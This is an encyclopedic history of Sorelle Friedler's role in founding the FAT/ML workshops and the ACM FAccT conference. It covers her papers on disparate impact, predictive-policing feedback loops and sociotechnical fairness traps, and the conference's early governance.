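# Sorelle Friedler and the founding of the ACM FAccT conference

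## The FAT/ML workshops and Friedler's part in them, 2014 to 2017

The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) is an annual research conference about the social effects of algorithmic systems, meaning software that makes or informs decisions such as who gets a loan or a job interview. ACM is the Association for Computing Machinery, a society for computing researchers and professionals. The conference first met in 2018, under the name FAT*, and grew out of a series of workshops on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML). Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College in Pennsylvania, works on machine learning, in which a program learns its rules from past examples. In particular, she studies whether such programs treat people fairly and whether anyone can understand their results. According to *Sorelle Friedler*, a profile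 by Data & Society, the research institute where she is an affiliate, she co-founded the conference and formerly co-chaired the program committees of both the conference and the workshops. Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt had already run one workshop before she joined the organizers.

Fairness, accountability and transparency raise different questions. Suppose a company trains a program on the résumés of people it has hired and uses it to rank new applicants. Fairness concerns the results, such as whether the program ranks women lower even though nobody intended it to. Accountability concerns who is responsible for those results and whether anyone can check them. An outsider might submit pairs of invented résumés that differ only in the name and compare the scores. Transparency concerns whether people can understand how the program ranks applicants. A company can offer one of these without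 the others. It might let auditors test the program while keeping the code secret, or publish code that even its own engineers cannot interpret.

### Montreal, 2014

Barocas and Hardt held the first workshop in Montreal on 12 December 2014, as part of NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They were responding partly to a 90-day review of "big data" that President Obama had ordered at the start of the year. In its report, the White House concluded that decisions informed by such data could discriminate without anyone intending it. In *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, Barocas and Hardt presented the workshop as a response to the report's call for more technical expertise. Most of their questions were ones an engineer could work on, such as how a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) can stay accurate once its designers remove discriminatory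 bias, and whether it stays accurate once the public knows which signals it relies on.

The blogger mathbabe, who sat on the closing panel, wrote up the day in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014). Michael Tschantz described experiments in which he and Anupam Datta set up fresh browsers as fake users. The fake men saw far more ads about getting jobs that paid over $200,000 than the fake women did. Ed Felten and Joshua Kroll proposed an encrypted paper trail that would let an institution prove it had applied the same algorithm to everybody. This is worth having but does not help if the algorithm itself is unfair. Friedler spoke there about her work with Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian on programs that sort résumés. Deleting race from the data does not make such programs fair, because other details, such as a zip code, can stand in for it.

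### The disparate impact paper

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) made the same argument at full length that month. The paper was a change of subject for Friedler, whose 2011 doctoral thesis dealt with geometric algorithms for moving objects.

Disparate impact is a doctrine of US discrimination law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required high school diplomas and intelligence test scores. The requirements never mentioned race, but they kept Black employees out of better jobs and had little to do with how well people did the work. To judge whether a gap between groups is large enough to worry about, US regulators use a rule of thumb called the 80 percent or four-fifths rule, which *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) traces to the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures.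 Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a firm, and it hires 50 of the men and 30 of the women. The women's selection rate is 0.6 times the men's, which is below the rule's threshold of 0.8, so the firm's hiring has a disparate impact on women. That is not illegal in itself, since the employer can still argue that the business needs the requirement that produced the gap.

Feldman and colleagues wanted a test that an auditor could run without seeing the employer's algorithm. The auditor takes the applicants' records, removes the column for sex, and trains a program to guess each applicant's sex from what remains. If even a good program cannot guess accurately, then no hiring algorithm that uses those records can treat men and women very differently.

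Friedler and her coauthors defined "cannot guess" using the balanced error rate, which is the average of the share of women the program takes for men and the share of men it takes for women. A coin toss scores 50 percent. They proved that the critical value is 1/2 − β/8, where β is the selection rate of the disadvantaged group. In the example β is 0.30, so the critical value is 0.4625. If even the best possible guesser has an error above 46.25 percent, the data are safe at that selection rate. The formula works because the firm's own decisions can serve as guesses. Guessing "man" for everyone hired and "woman" for everyone rejected is wrong for 30 percent of the women and 50 percent of the men, an average of 40 percent. That is below 46.25 percent, so the decisions reveal applicants' sex to a degree that the 80 percent rule does not allow.

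The authors acknowledged that the test becomes weaker as β shrinks, because the critical value rises toward the error rate of a coin toss. They imagined a company under investigation that interviews many minority applicants it has no intention of hiring. This lowers its selection rate for that group and makes its discrimination harder to detect.

The second half of the paper describes a way to repair data that fail. The method replaces each person's score with one that depends only on their rank within their own group. In the paper's example, which uses invented test scores, women average 550 and men 400. After the repair, both groups average 475. A man who had scored 500 and a woman who had scored 750 rank equally high within their groups, so both now get 625. The repaired scores no longer reveal anyone's sex but preserve the order within each group. Mathbabe, who heard Friedler explain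 the ranking idea in Montreal, called it essentially affirmative action and meant that as a point in its favor.

In experiments on three data sets, including the exam results of 118 firefighters from the Supreme Court case *Ricci v. DeStefano*, three standard kinds of classifier produced no disparate impact on any data that the test had certified. Repairing data can make classifiers less accurate, so the paper also describes partial repairs, which let the user choose a balance between accuracy and removing disparate impact. The analysis covers only two groups at a time and leaves out statistical significance, which matters a good deal when a firm has hired only a few people.

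Feldman and colleagues published the paper in the 2015 proceedings of KDD, a large data mining conference. The five authors listed themselves alphabetically, so Friedler's position as second author does not indicate her share of the work.

### Lille, New York, Halifax

The second workshop met on 11 July 2015 in Lille, France, at ICML, another leading machine learning conference. The call for papers, *cfp. Workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (2015), lists seven organizers, including Friedler for the first time. The others were Barocas, Hardt, Kroll, Scheidegger, Venkatasubramanian and Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research. All five newcomers had spoken in Montreal or contributed to work that a colleague presented there, so Barocas and Hardt seem to have recruited from their own program. Three of the seven had co-written the disparate impact paper.

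The organizers asked for four-page papers, plus a page for references. Submissions were due on 1 May, with decisions to follow on 10 May. The questions were still mostly technical, but one was about a practical problem. To find out whether a program harms Black applicants, someone has to know which applicants are Black, and there are good reasons to limit who collects that information. Another was about the ethical obligations of researchers whose models affect people's lives.

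The third workshop was held in New York on 18 November 2016, alongside a Data Transparency Lab conference. Scheidegger had left the organizers, leaving six. FAT/ML's *Call for Papers* for that year also lists Friedler and Venkatasubramanian as co-chairs of the program committee, which reviews submissions and picks the talks. The committee had 13 members, most of them computer scientists, though a couple worked outside universities and companies, such as Kristian Lum of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. Co-chairing it was Friedler's first specific role in the series beyond being one of the organizers.

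In the 2016 call, the workshop's ambitions also began to outgrow its format. The organizers said they wanted to address fairness, accountability and transparency with "computationally rigorous methods". They also asked whether researchers should look only to the law for definitions of fairness, whether an algorithm can follow a legal definition at all, and whether anyone could get beyond the 80 percent rule, on which two chairs had just based a paper. They asked who decides what counts as fair once fairness becomes a target for a machine learning system, and whether it was dangerous to turn fairness into a computational problem. These questions are for lawyers, philosophers and sociologists at least as much as for programmers, and it is hard to see how any of them could answer one properly in four two-column pages.

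The fourth workshop took place in Halifax, Canada, in August 2017, according to the publication list in MPI-SWS's *(F)airness, (A)ccountability, (T)ransparency and (E)xplainability in Data-driven Decision Systems*. ACM's *KDD 2017 Showcases the Latest in Data Science and Machine Learning* (2017) reports that KDD met in the same city that month, so the workshop again coincided with a larger conference. Friedler was certainly a co-chair in 2016, but her Data & Society profile gives no years for the role, so it is unclear whether she also held it in Halifax.

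The workshops were non-archival throughout this period. The organizers posted papers on the workshop's website, but these did not count as formal publications. This helped a young field, because researchers could present unfinished work, get comments, and still submit the full version to a journal or a large conference. Muhammad Bilal Zafar and colleagues, for example, presented a paper on fairness in classification in Halifax in August 2017 and published it at NIPS that December.

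As the field grew, this arrangement scattered the finished research across general conferences, where referees had no particular reason to know discrimination law. Zafar's paper went to NIPS, and Friedler's had gone to KDD. Legal scholars and sociologists had even less to gain, since a short paper on a website counts for little in their professions and NIPS was not going to print the long one. The organizers plainly saw part of this problem. In 2016 they urged people with well-developed papers to submit them to a special issue of the journal *Big Data*, which several of the organizers were editing, with a deadline six days after the workshop's.

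Meanwhile, other groups had started workshops on recommender systems, language processing and data transparency. FAT* (2018) listed these, along with FAT/ML, as the workshops the new stand-alone conference was building on. The conference did not immediately replace FAT/ML, which met for a fifth time in Stockholm in July 2018. Its papers were still four pages long and non-archival.

### The Principles for Accountable Algorithms

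The workshops were for researchers, but in 2016 Friedler also helped write a set of principles for the people who build these systems. According to Schloss Dagstuhl's *Data, Responsibly*, 39 people, most of them computer scientists, attended a week-long seminar at the German research center that July and split into seven working groups, one of which drafted the principles. Abiteboul, Miklau and colleagues, who edited the seminar's report, printed the draft under the names of Nicholas Diakopoulos, a University of Maryland researcher who studied how journalists investigate algorithms, and Friedler, and credited eleven others for joint work.

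That draft had seven principles. Diakopoulos, Friedler and colleagues kept five in *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*. They said they dropped privacy and experiments on human subjects because others had covered those well. FAT/ML published the document on its website, and CITP, Princeton's technology policy center, sent its audience there when Friedler came to speak about it. Only three of the thirteen authors (Barocas, Friedler and Venkatasubramanian) were also organizing FAT/ML that year, so the Principles are more accurately described as the work of the Dagstuhl group, led by Diakopoulos and Friedler, with FAT/ML as the publisher.

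The authors started from the premise that a person is always responsible for an algorithm's decisions. They defined accountability as an obligation to report, explain or justify those decisions and to reduce the harm they do. Their five principles are responsibility, explainability, accuracy, auditability and fairness.

The company would have to put a named person in charge of the program's social effects, publish contact details, and give applicants a way to complain and get mistakes fixed. It would also need a plan for eventually shutting the program down. It would have to explain a rejection to the applicant in plain language, let her see and correct the data it holds on her, and describe where the training data came from. For accuracy, it would check a random sample of the records by hand, publish the share that contained errors, and test how far the rankings shift when the inputs are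 slightly off. For auditability, it would let outsiders query the program, and its terms of service would allow researchers to automate their queries. If the data were too sensitive for that, it could bring in a designated third party.

Under fairness, the authors wanted developers to talk to people who know the setting and to calculate the program's error rates for each group separately. The 80 percent rule, by contrast, only compares the share of each group that gets through. A program that picks 40 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women passes that rule. But if 60 of the women and 40 of the men were qualified, it has turned away at least 20 qualified women and possibly no qualified men. The authors did not choose between the two standards. They had deliberately left some of their terms vague so that the principles would fit many kinds of system.

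In the social impact statement, developers answer a list of questions for each principle, beginning with who is responsible if the product harms its users. They revisit the statement at least three times, at the design stage, before launch and after launch, and publish it when the system goes live.

The principles are recommendations and bind no one. A company writes its own statement, decides how much it can disclose, and faces no consequences if it never writes one. Diakopoulos and Friedler (2016) presented the principles to a wider public in *How to Hold Algorithms Accountable*, published in *MIT Technology Review* on 17 November, the day before the New York workshop. They explained that by responsibility they meant having a person inside the firm with the authority to change the system, not legal responsibility.

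It is hard to tell how many developers followed the Principles. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, lists them in its online catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, in an entry titled *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*. The OECD states that it neither vets nor endorses the tools in the catalogue. Users can describe in the entry how they applied the tool, but none have done so.

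## The first conference in 2018 and Friedler's work as program co-chair

The new conference met on 23 and 24 February 2018 at New York University's law school, under the name FAT*. The asterisk, pronounced "star", is a programmer's wildcard that stands for any field, whereas FAT/ML had covered only machine learning. Solon Barocas of Cornell was general chair. Friedler and Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, chaired the program committee. FAccT's list of organizers also includes two local chairs from NYU, 15 track chairs who each helped oversee the papers on one topic, and 46 committee members. Of the seven people who organized the Lille workshop in 2015, only Hardt had no listed role.

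A program chair is responsible for what people present at a conference, and a general chair for almost everything else. The conference first wrote this division down in its bylaws in January 2020 and has since amended them (FAccT, 2023), so they are only a rough guide to 2018. Under the bylaws, program chairs write the call for papers, recruit the reviewers and get the accepted papers published. General chairs draw up the budget, book the venue and run registration. Both help choose the keynote speakers.

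For the 2018 conference, Friedler and Wilson signed the call for papers as "the PC Chairs" and took tutorial proposals by email. They also edited the proceedings and wrote the preface, according to *Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* (2018) from the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research (PMLR), a series that publishes conference papers. They did all of this jointly, so there is no way to tell which of them thought of a particular rule.

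### The call for papers

Friedler and Wilson needed a review process for people who disagree about what a good paper looks like. A theorist may want a proof, a lawyer a close reading of a statute, and a sociologist a year of interviews. In the call, which FAccT still has on its website, they divided the conference into six topics:

1. Theory and security
2. Statistics, machine learning, data mining, language processing and computer vision
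3. Programming languages, databases and other systems, such as recommenders
4. Visualization, studies of users and the ways people interact with computers
5. Audits of algorithms and other kinds of measurement
6. Law, policy and social science

Authors picked one or more topics, and their choice determined who could review the paper, so a paper on discrimination law could go to referees who knew the law. If authors chose badly, the program chairs could move the paper. Each topic had its own chairs. Those for law, policy and social science were danah boyd, of Microsoft Research and Data & Society, and Ryan Calo, of the University of Washington. The division favored computing, since law, policy and all of social science shared one topic.

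The workshops had let authors present a paper and still publish it elsewhere. Friedler and Wilson kept this as a non-archival option, under which only an abstract appeared in the proceedings. Computer scientists, who often treat a conference paper as the final publication, could choose to have the full text printed instead. When announcing the conference to internet researchers, boyd described the non-archival option as key for anyone who wanted to submit to a journal afterwards.

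Friedler and Wilson held archival and non-archival papers to the same standard and did not tell reviewers which kind they were reading. Reviewers who knew might have been more lenient with papers that would never appear in full, which would have made the non-archival option a second-class track. Only two of the 17 accepted papers take up a single page in the proceedings, the length the chairs set for non-archival work. Both came from the sort of authors the option was meant for. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles wrote one, on the legal right to an explanation. The other, on automated analysis of social media posts, came mainly from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy organization.

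Review was double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers did not know each other's names. This is common in computer science, but it has an added benefit at a conference that mixes fields. Reviewers recognize famous names mostly in their own discipline, so hiding names helps newcomers. The anonymity was imperfect because researchers in this field often post drafts online. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), which Friedler co-wrote, had been public since June, months before the October deadline, so a reviewer could have found its authors by searching for the title.

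The ethics rules covered experiments on users or live systems, and research with sensitive personal data. Authors had to protect privacy, get informed consent from people they put at risk, and avoid deception unless the research required it. Expectations about ethics review differ widely between fields; a psychologist expects to go through a university ethics board, while a computer scientist who tests a hiring website with fake applicants may not think of the work as research on people. Friedler and Wilson warned that a board's approval might not be enough. If the committee had concerns, it would weigh a paper's ethical soundness just as it weighed its technical soundness.

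Papers could be 8 to 10 pages long, compared with 4 at the workshops, which gave legal and philosophical arguments more room. Authors could write in Word instead of LaTeX, a typesetting system that computer scientists use but most lawyers do not. They could also submit longer versions of workshop papers, so people who had presented at FAT/ML did not have to start a new paper.

Few of these ideas were new. Friedler and Wilson wrote that their call "borrows liberally" from those of five earlier events: FAT/ML, FATWEB, a workshop on ethics in language processing, and two established conferences, IMC on internet measurement and CSCW on how people work together through computers. Their contribution was to combine these ideas for a mixed audience.

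FAccT (2026) kept the non-archival option, but its program chairs, who managed 985 submissions and 640 reviewers, described consistent review across disciplines as an ongoing challenge.

### The program

In a press release of 30 January 2018, FAccT announced 17 peer-reviewed papers, 6 tutorials and more than 450 expected attendees. Google, Facebook's research arm, the software firm H2O.ai, the MacArthur Foundation and the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative funded the conference. Ekstrand's *CFP*, which announced the following year's call, put the acceptance rate at 25 percent, which implies roughly 70 submissions. The conference sold out quickly and had a waiting list of several hundred, according to Ekstrand and Veale's *Call for Participation* for the 2019 meeting.

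The organizers ran the paper sessions one at a time, so lawyers and computer scientists heard the same talks. FAccT's schedule lists Selbst and Powles on the right to an explanation, then a machine learning paper by Friedler and two Haverford colleagues, then a critique of how courts use risk scores. The keynotes also paired speakers with discussants from other fields. Latanya Sweeney, who directs Harvard's Data Privacy Lab, argued that technology designers had become unelected policymakers, and a law professor, Jason Schultz, responded. Deborah Hellman, a legal scholar, spoke about what makes discrimination wrong, with the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork as her discussant.

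The tutorials were the most direct attempt to get the disciplines to understand each other. FAccT's call for tutorials asked for two kinds, each an hour long and suitable for beginners. In a hands-on tutorial, participants tried out software on their own laptops. The software had to be open-source because the chairs did not want to promote closed tools at a conference about transparency. In a translation tutorial, someone from one field explained its concepts so that people in another could use them.

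Four of the six tutorials explained ideas across fields, two for computer scientists and two for social scientists. For computer scientists, Elizabeth Bender of the Legal Aid Society, the statistician Kristian Lum and the entrepreneur Terrence Wilkerson explained what happens to people jailed before trial. Programmers who build tools to predict whether defendants will return to court ought to know this, and are unlikely to learn it from the data. Kelly Trindel, who had worked on employment discrimination for the federal government, covered hiring software. For social scientists, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton went through 21 definitions of fairness and their politics, and three Berkeley researchers proposed a shared vocabulary. The tutorials ran three at a time, so nobody could attend more than two.

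### The two awards

The program committee gave two best-paper awards, one for a technical contribution and one for technical work with an interdisciplinary perspective, so it did not have to compare the two kinds of work for a single prize.

Aditya Menon and Robert Williamson won the technical award for "The Cost of Fairness in Binary Classification." In binary classification, a program sorts cases into two groups, such as loans to approve and loans to refuse. A lender that adds a fairness requirement may have to accept less accurate decisions. Menon and Williamson calculated the minimum loss of accuracy and gave an algorithm that achieves the best available trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

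The second award went to a study of a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018) examined a program that helps staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The researchers had helped build the program they were assessing, but their assessment was unusually frank.

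Staff at the hotline often have to decide without meeting the family. The program searches county records on everyone named in the call, including earlier reports, jail stays and mental health treatment. It then estimates how likely the child is to end up in foster care within two years if the county investigates. Staff see the result as a score from 1 to 20, with 20 for the riskiest twentieth of cases. If the score was 18 or above, they had to investigate unless a supervisor overruled it. The program doesn't use the allegation itself, so it can detect a long history of trouble but miss an emergency the caller has just described.

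Chouldechova and her coauthors first checked whether a score meant the same thing for Black and white children. They tested a close copy of the program on 14,417 records that they had kept out of its training. Among children who scored 20, about 50 percent of the Black children and 30 percent of the white children went into foster care. A white child with a 20 was about as likely to be placed as a Black child with an 18. At the top of the scale, the program overstated the risk to white children relative to Black children. The researchers cautioned that foster care is a stand-in for serious maltreatment, and that it may be a better one for some groups than for others.

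They then looked at what people did with the scores. Supervisors overruled nearly one in four of the supposedly mandatory investigations, and some supervisors did so much more readily than others. Staff decisions followed their own assessments of risk and safety more closely than the program's. Fairness is therefore, in the authors' words, "a process property, not just a model property", and correcting the scores would not guarantee equal treatment of families.

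The authors also disclosed two mistakes in their original testing that made the program look more accurate than it was. They had split some siblings from the same call between the training data and the test data. Since siblings usually have the same outcome, the training data in effect contained some of the test answers. They had also picked the program's 71 predictors using all the data, including the part meant for the test. A third problem, which had no easy fix, was that the county rarely learns what would have happened to children it chose not to investigate, so the authors could test the program properly only on those it did investigate.

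In the press release, Friedler praised the paper for "including both statistical assessment and social context" and called it an example of "the type of work we hope FAT* continues to encourage". This is her clearest statement of what she wanted from the conference. She was asking for both kinds of analysis in a single paper, which is more demanding than bringing lawyers and programmers to the same event.

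Allegheny County was still using the program in 2024, according to its Department of Human Services (2024). The award-winning paper could not show whether such scores make children safer. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment in which giving workers access to a similar 1-to-20 score reduced later hospital stays for conditions associated with maltreatment. The overall rate of investigations stayed the same.

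### Runaway feedback loops

Chouldechova and her coauthors chose to predict foster care because hotline staff do not make that decision, so they cannot easily make the program's predictions come true. Friedler's own paper at the conference, *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018), studied programs that lack this protection. These programs use crime records to direct police patrols. Officers find crime where they patrol, their reports go back into the program, and the program sends them to the same places again.

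The authors modeled this with an urn, a standard device in probability theory. For a city with two neighborhoods, A and B, the urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a blue ball for each in B. Every morning the program draws a ball at random, sends the police to the matching neighborhood, and puts the ball back. If the police discover a crime there, the program adds another ball of the same color.

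Suppose the neighborhoods are equally dangerous, and the police find a crime on half of their visits to each. The urn starts with 6 red balls for A and 4 blue ones for B, perhaps because officers used to patrol A more. Over 100 days, the police will on average visit A 60 times and find 30 crimes, and visit B 40 times and find 20. The urn will then have about 36 red balls and 24 blue, which is still 60 percent red. The new data seem to confirm the old data, although the true split is even. In any single run, early luck will move the red share up or down before it settles, but the share has no tendency to move toward 50 percent.

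With unequal crime rates the result is more extreme. Say the police find a crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B. A proportionate program would send them to B on 11 days out of 21, or about 52 percent of the time. If the urn starts with equal numbers of balls, it does roughly this at first, and about 52 percent of the new balls are blue. But when 90 percent of the balls are blue, so are almost 91 percent of the new ones. The blue share is always a little higher among new balls than among those already in the urn, so it keeps growing. In the long run the police go to B almost every day because of a difference of one percentage point.

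The correction throws away some of the records. When the police discover a crime, the program keeps the record with a probability equal to the chance that it would have sent them to the other neighborhood. If it sends them to A 90 percent of the time, it drops 90 percent of the crimes they find in A and 10 percent of those they find in B. Over 1,000 days, at the same crime rates of 10 and 11 percent, the police make 900 visits to A and find 90 crimes, and the program keeps 9. They make 100 visits to B and find 11 crimes, and it keeps 9.9. The records it keeps are in the ratio 10 to 11, the same as the true crime rates, and the urn gradually moves toward that ratio.

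As in the disparate impact paper, Friedler and her coauthors changed the data rather than the algorithm, so a city could apply the correction to software whose code it cannot see. They also simulated the problem with crime data from Oakland, California. Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop because they do not depend on where the police are, but Ensign and colleagues found that such reports do not remove it.

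The model is simple and holds crime rates fixed, so patrols never deter anyone. The correction adjusts only for how often the police visit a neighborhood, not for how they behave there. If officers in A make arrests for things that officers in B ignore, the corrected records will still make A look more dangerous.

### Papers by the organizers

Friedler co-chaired the program, co-edited the proceedings and co-wrote two of the 17 papers. Ten of the 17, including hers, had at least one author who was a program chair, a track chair or a committee member. Chouldechova, whose paper won an award, chaired a track. So did Scheidegger, one of Friedler's coauthors on the policing paper. Another coauthor on that paper, Venkatasubramanian, was publications chair and sat on the committee. The field was so small that a rule against submissions by organizers would have excluded many of the people working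 in it.

The usual safeguard is to keep authors away from decisions about their own papers. Wilson had no paper in the program, so he could have handled both of Friedler's, but it is not known whether he did. The 2018 call had no rule on conflicts of interest. In later guidance, FAccT (2024) explicitly allowed reviewers and area chairs (who oversee reviews for a group of papers) to submit their own work, and said it would handle conflicts within its reviewing software.

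## New governance, new tracks and a new name, 2019 to 2020

FAT* changes its chairs every year, so two committees choose the next chairs and keep track of problems from past conferences. The Executive Committee manages the conference from year to year, and the larger Steering Committee represents the researchers who take part. Both were active by January 2019, when the conference met for the second time, in Atlanta.

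### Two committees, a plan and a publisher

The Steering Committee first ratified FAccT's bylaws on 8 January 2020. Under the current text, the Executive Committee has seven to nine members, helps select the program chairs and can dismiss any chair by a two-thirds vote. It also invites bids from prospective general chairs, who must each propose a location. The Steering Committee votes on the bids, and if it approves several, the Executive Committee picks one. The Steering Committee also approves new members of the Executive Committee and can change the bylaws by a two-thirds vote. FAccT compares the Steering Committee to an advisory board, but it has more power than most advisory boards because it can reject a proposed venue.

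Friedler was a program chair at the first conference, in 2018, and had papers of her own there. FAccT's bylaws allow program chairs to submit papers, but not with each other, so that one of them is always free to oversee the review. Their papers cannot win awards. Friedler's 2018 papers would have been allowed under this rule. FAccT's list of amendments does not mention the rule, so it probably dates from 2020.

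The strategic plan is older than the bylaws. According to ACM FAccT (2019), the Executive Committee agreed on it on 15 January 2019, and the Steering Committee ratified it on 31 January, the last day of the Atlanta meeting. Its eight goals include being a top-tier place to publish, giving both computer scientists and people from other disciplines a "home", and staying independent. Under the plan, the conference should turn away research on purely hypothetical problems and research without "deep engagement with the social component of problems". Taken literally, this could exclude much mathematical work, but ACM FAccT describes the plan as aspirational, and the 2020 program still had many technical papers, including two on auctions for online ads.

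The conference also affiliated with ACM in January 2019, and ACM took over publishing the proceedings. Biometric Update's *ACM to host conference on algorithmic fairness, accountability, and transparency* reported that the Atlanta meeting was the first FAT* held as an ACM conference. Under the bylaws, general chairs file paperwork with ACM and need its approval for their budget. The conference's own committees and chairs still choose the site, organizers and papers, which let it join a large society while keeping independence as a goal.

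### Friedler on the Executive Committee

ACM FAccT lists seven Executive Committee members for 2019: Solon Barocas, Sorelle Friedler, Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research, Brent Hecht of Northwestern University, Kristian Lum, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Christo Wilson. Most of them had helped organize the workshops or the first conference.

Friedler was a member by 2019, though it is unclear whether she joined earlier. ACM FAccT lists her as a former member without giving dates. Swarthmore College's *Sorelle Friedler ’04 Joins White House Office of Science and Technology Policy* still called her a member when she took that job, which she held from July 2021 to December 2022, according to her curriculum vitae (Friedler, 2025). SIIA, a software industry association, described her as a former member while she was still in the job. If both descriptions were up to date, she stepped down between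 the middle of 2021 and the end of 2022.

That is longer than the two-year term limit at the time. The current bylaws allow one-year extensions when at least half of the committee would otherwise leave together, which could easily happen to a founding committee. The committee acted as a group, so none of the decisions described here can be credited to Friedler alone.

### Fairness and abstraction

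Her views are easier to find in a paper she co-wrote for the Atlanta meeting. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019) argued that computer scientists had been looking for fairness in the wrong place. Her co-authors were Andrew Selbst, a legal scholar; danah boyd; Venkatasubramanian; and Janet Vertesi, a sociologist at Princeton. Selbst is listed first and the others alphabetically, which suggests that he led the work but not who contributed which part.

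Programmers rely on abstraction, which means describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else. Selbst and colleagues argued that this is a problem for fairness research because fairness is a property of a court or an employer, not of the software it uses. They wanted researchers to study the whole sociotechnical system, meaning the technology together with the people, institutions and rules around it, and they described five "traps" for researchers who study the technology alone.

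Their main example was the pretrial risk score. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant, set bail or keep the defendant in jail until trial. The score estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date.

Designers fall into the framing trap when they model the software but not the people who use it. Suppose a program recommends jail for 30 of 100 Black defendants and 30 of 100 white defendants, and its designers promise equal treatment on that basis. If the judge follows every recommendation for the Black defendants but releases 10 of the 30 white ones, the court jails 30 Black defendants and 20 white ones. To make any promise about the court's decisions, the designers would have to model the judge too. The hotline supervisors in Allegheny County had shown that this worry is realistic.

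Programmers fall into the portability trap because they like code that works anywhere. Predicting who will miss court and predicting who will be a bad employee look to them like the same task, because both sort people into two groups. But a wrong prediction can lose someone a job offer in one case and her freedom in the other, so a definition of fairness that suits an employer may not suit a court. Two courts may also differ too much to use the same risk score. Selbst and colleagues compared this to a case studied by the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, in which French generators and light bulbs failed in West Africa because the engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for electricity. A risk score should come with a clear account of its intended uses and limits.

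The formalism trap is to treat fairness as something a formula can capture. One difficulty is that reasonable formulas conflict. Suppose a program flags defendants it predicts will miss court. In one group of 100 defendants, 50 would miss court, and the program flags 40 people, 30 of them correctly. In a second group of 100, 20 would miss court, and the program flags 16 people, 12 of them correctly. The flags are equally accurate in both groups, since three out of four flagged people would miss court. But the program wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in the first group who would appear, or 20 percent, and only 4 of the 80 in the second, or 5 percent.

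A similar dispute arose over COMPAS, a commercial risk score. Journalists at ProPublica objected to its unequal error rates, and its maker, Northpointe, replied that it was equally accurate for each group. There is no mathematical way to choose between these standards. Selbst and colleagues suggested that courts might care most about false alarms, because those keep people locked up.

The other difficulty is that fairness often depends on how someone reaches a decision. A fired worker loses her job whatever the reason, but her employer breaks the law if the reason was her race. Similarly, comparing detention rates does not show whether a defense lawyer could challenge errors in the data behind a score. Friedler and her coauthors used her own disparate impact paper as an example, because it had turned the 80 percent rule into a formula. In law, the rule is only the first step, and even an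 employer whose business needs a hiring test can lose if it refused a less discriminatory one that works just as well.

A score also changes the court that adopts it, which Selbst and colleagues called the ripple effect trap. Judges may defer to the number because it looks rigorous, or resent it as interference by a private company, and they may behave differently once they have seen a few hundred scores. Defendants adapt too. COMPAS relied partly on a questionnaire that asked, for example, how many of a person's friends had been arrested, and defendants can easily guess which answer looks better. If the designers assumed honest answers, the scores will be wrong. A newly elected government could even use a tool meant to get people out of jail to keep them in. Selbst and colleagues recommended pilot studies to catch some of these effects early.

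The solutionism trap is to assume that the court needs a program at all. If the aim is to jail fewer people before trial, a court could release those charged with nonviolent crimes without scoring them. Missing court may also be largely a sign of poverty, in which case a risk score partly measures how poor someone is. "Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" advised designers to go through the traps in reverse order, so that they ask whether to build anything before they ask how. Where the law requires a risk tool, as Pennsylvania's did for sentencing, designers would go straight to the other four traps.

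This diagnosis is good but less useful as a set of instructions. Nobody can model everything around a court, and the authors admitted that trying would destroy the benefits of abstraction. They considered it enough for a model to include at least one social element alongside the technology. But they gave no rule for choosing that element, and a designer who adds the judge may still leave out the police who decide whom to arrest. They also did not test whether teams that work through the five traps build fairer systems. *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2025) applied the idea to a real case, tracing how bad abstractions in a public employment service's tender for a recommender system affected the rest of the design.

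Friedler also continued to work on portable tools. According to the ACM FAccT schedule, she, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian taught a tutorial on a fairness toolkit the day before Selbst and colleagues presented their paper. The tutorial was called "pip install fairness", after the command for adding a package to Python. Researchers can build a toolkit and still warn people about its limits, but the title presents fairness as something that can be installed like any other package, which is close to the portability trap.

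### Benthall's criticism

The first conference had already drawn a related but more political complaint. In *Critical reflections on FAT* 2018*, Sebastian Benthall judged the New York meeting a success with great promise, but objected to what he called the "mathematization of ethics", with Menon and Williamson's prize-winning paper as his main example. He thought it natural for computer scientists to look for the mathematical form of an ethical problem. But they had found that definitions of fairness conflict, and in his view this showed that choosing between them was a political question without a scientific answer.

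His larger complaint was about technology companies. They respond to profit, regulation and their customers, so they would have reasons to be unfair even if their engineers knew how to write perfectly fair software. Few of the papers criticized these companies directly, and many were about software used by local governments instead.

He also described an awkward moment. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had found that commercial face recognition worked less well on women and darker-skinned people, especially darker-skinned women. They reported proudly that some of the companies had since improved their products. Part of the audience considered this a victory, but others found it hard to celebrate because the companies had also improved a tool for surveillance.

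Benthall saw the conference as full of well-intentioned people looking for "technical band-aids" for "systemic social and economic problems". He connected this to what the philosopher Nancy Fraser calls progressive neoliberalism, an alliance between the innovation sector and identity-based activist movements. He suggested adding a J, for justice, to the conference's name.

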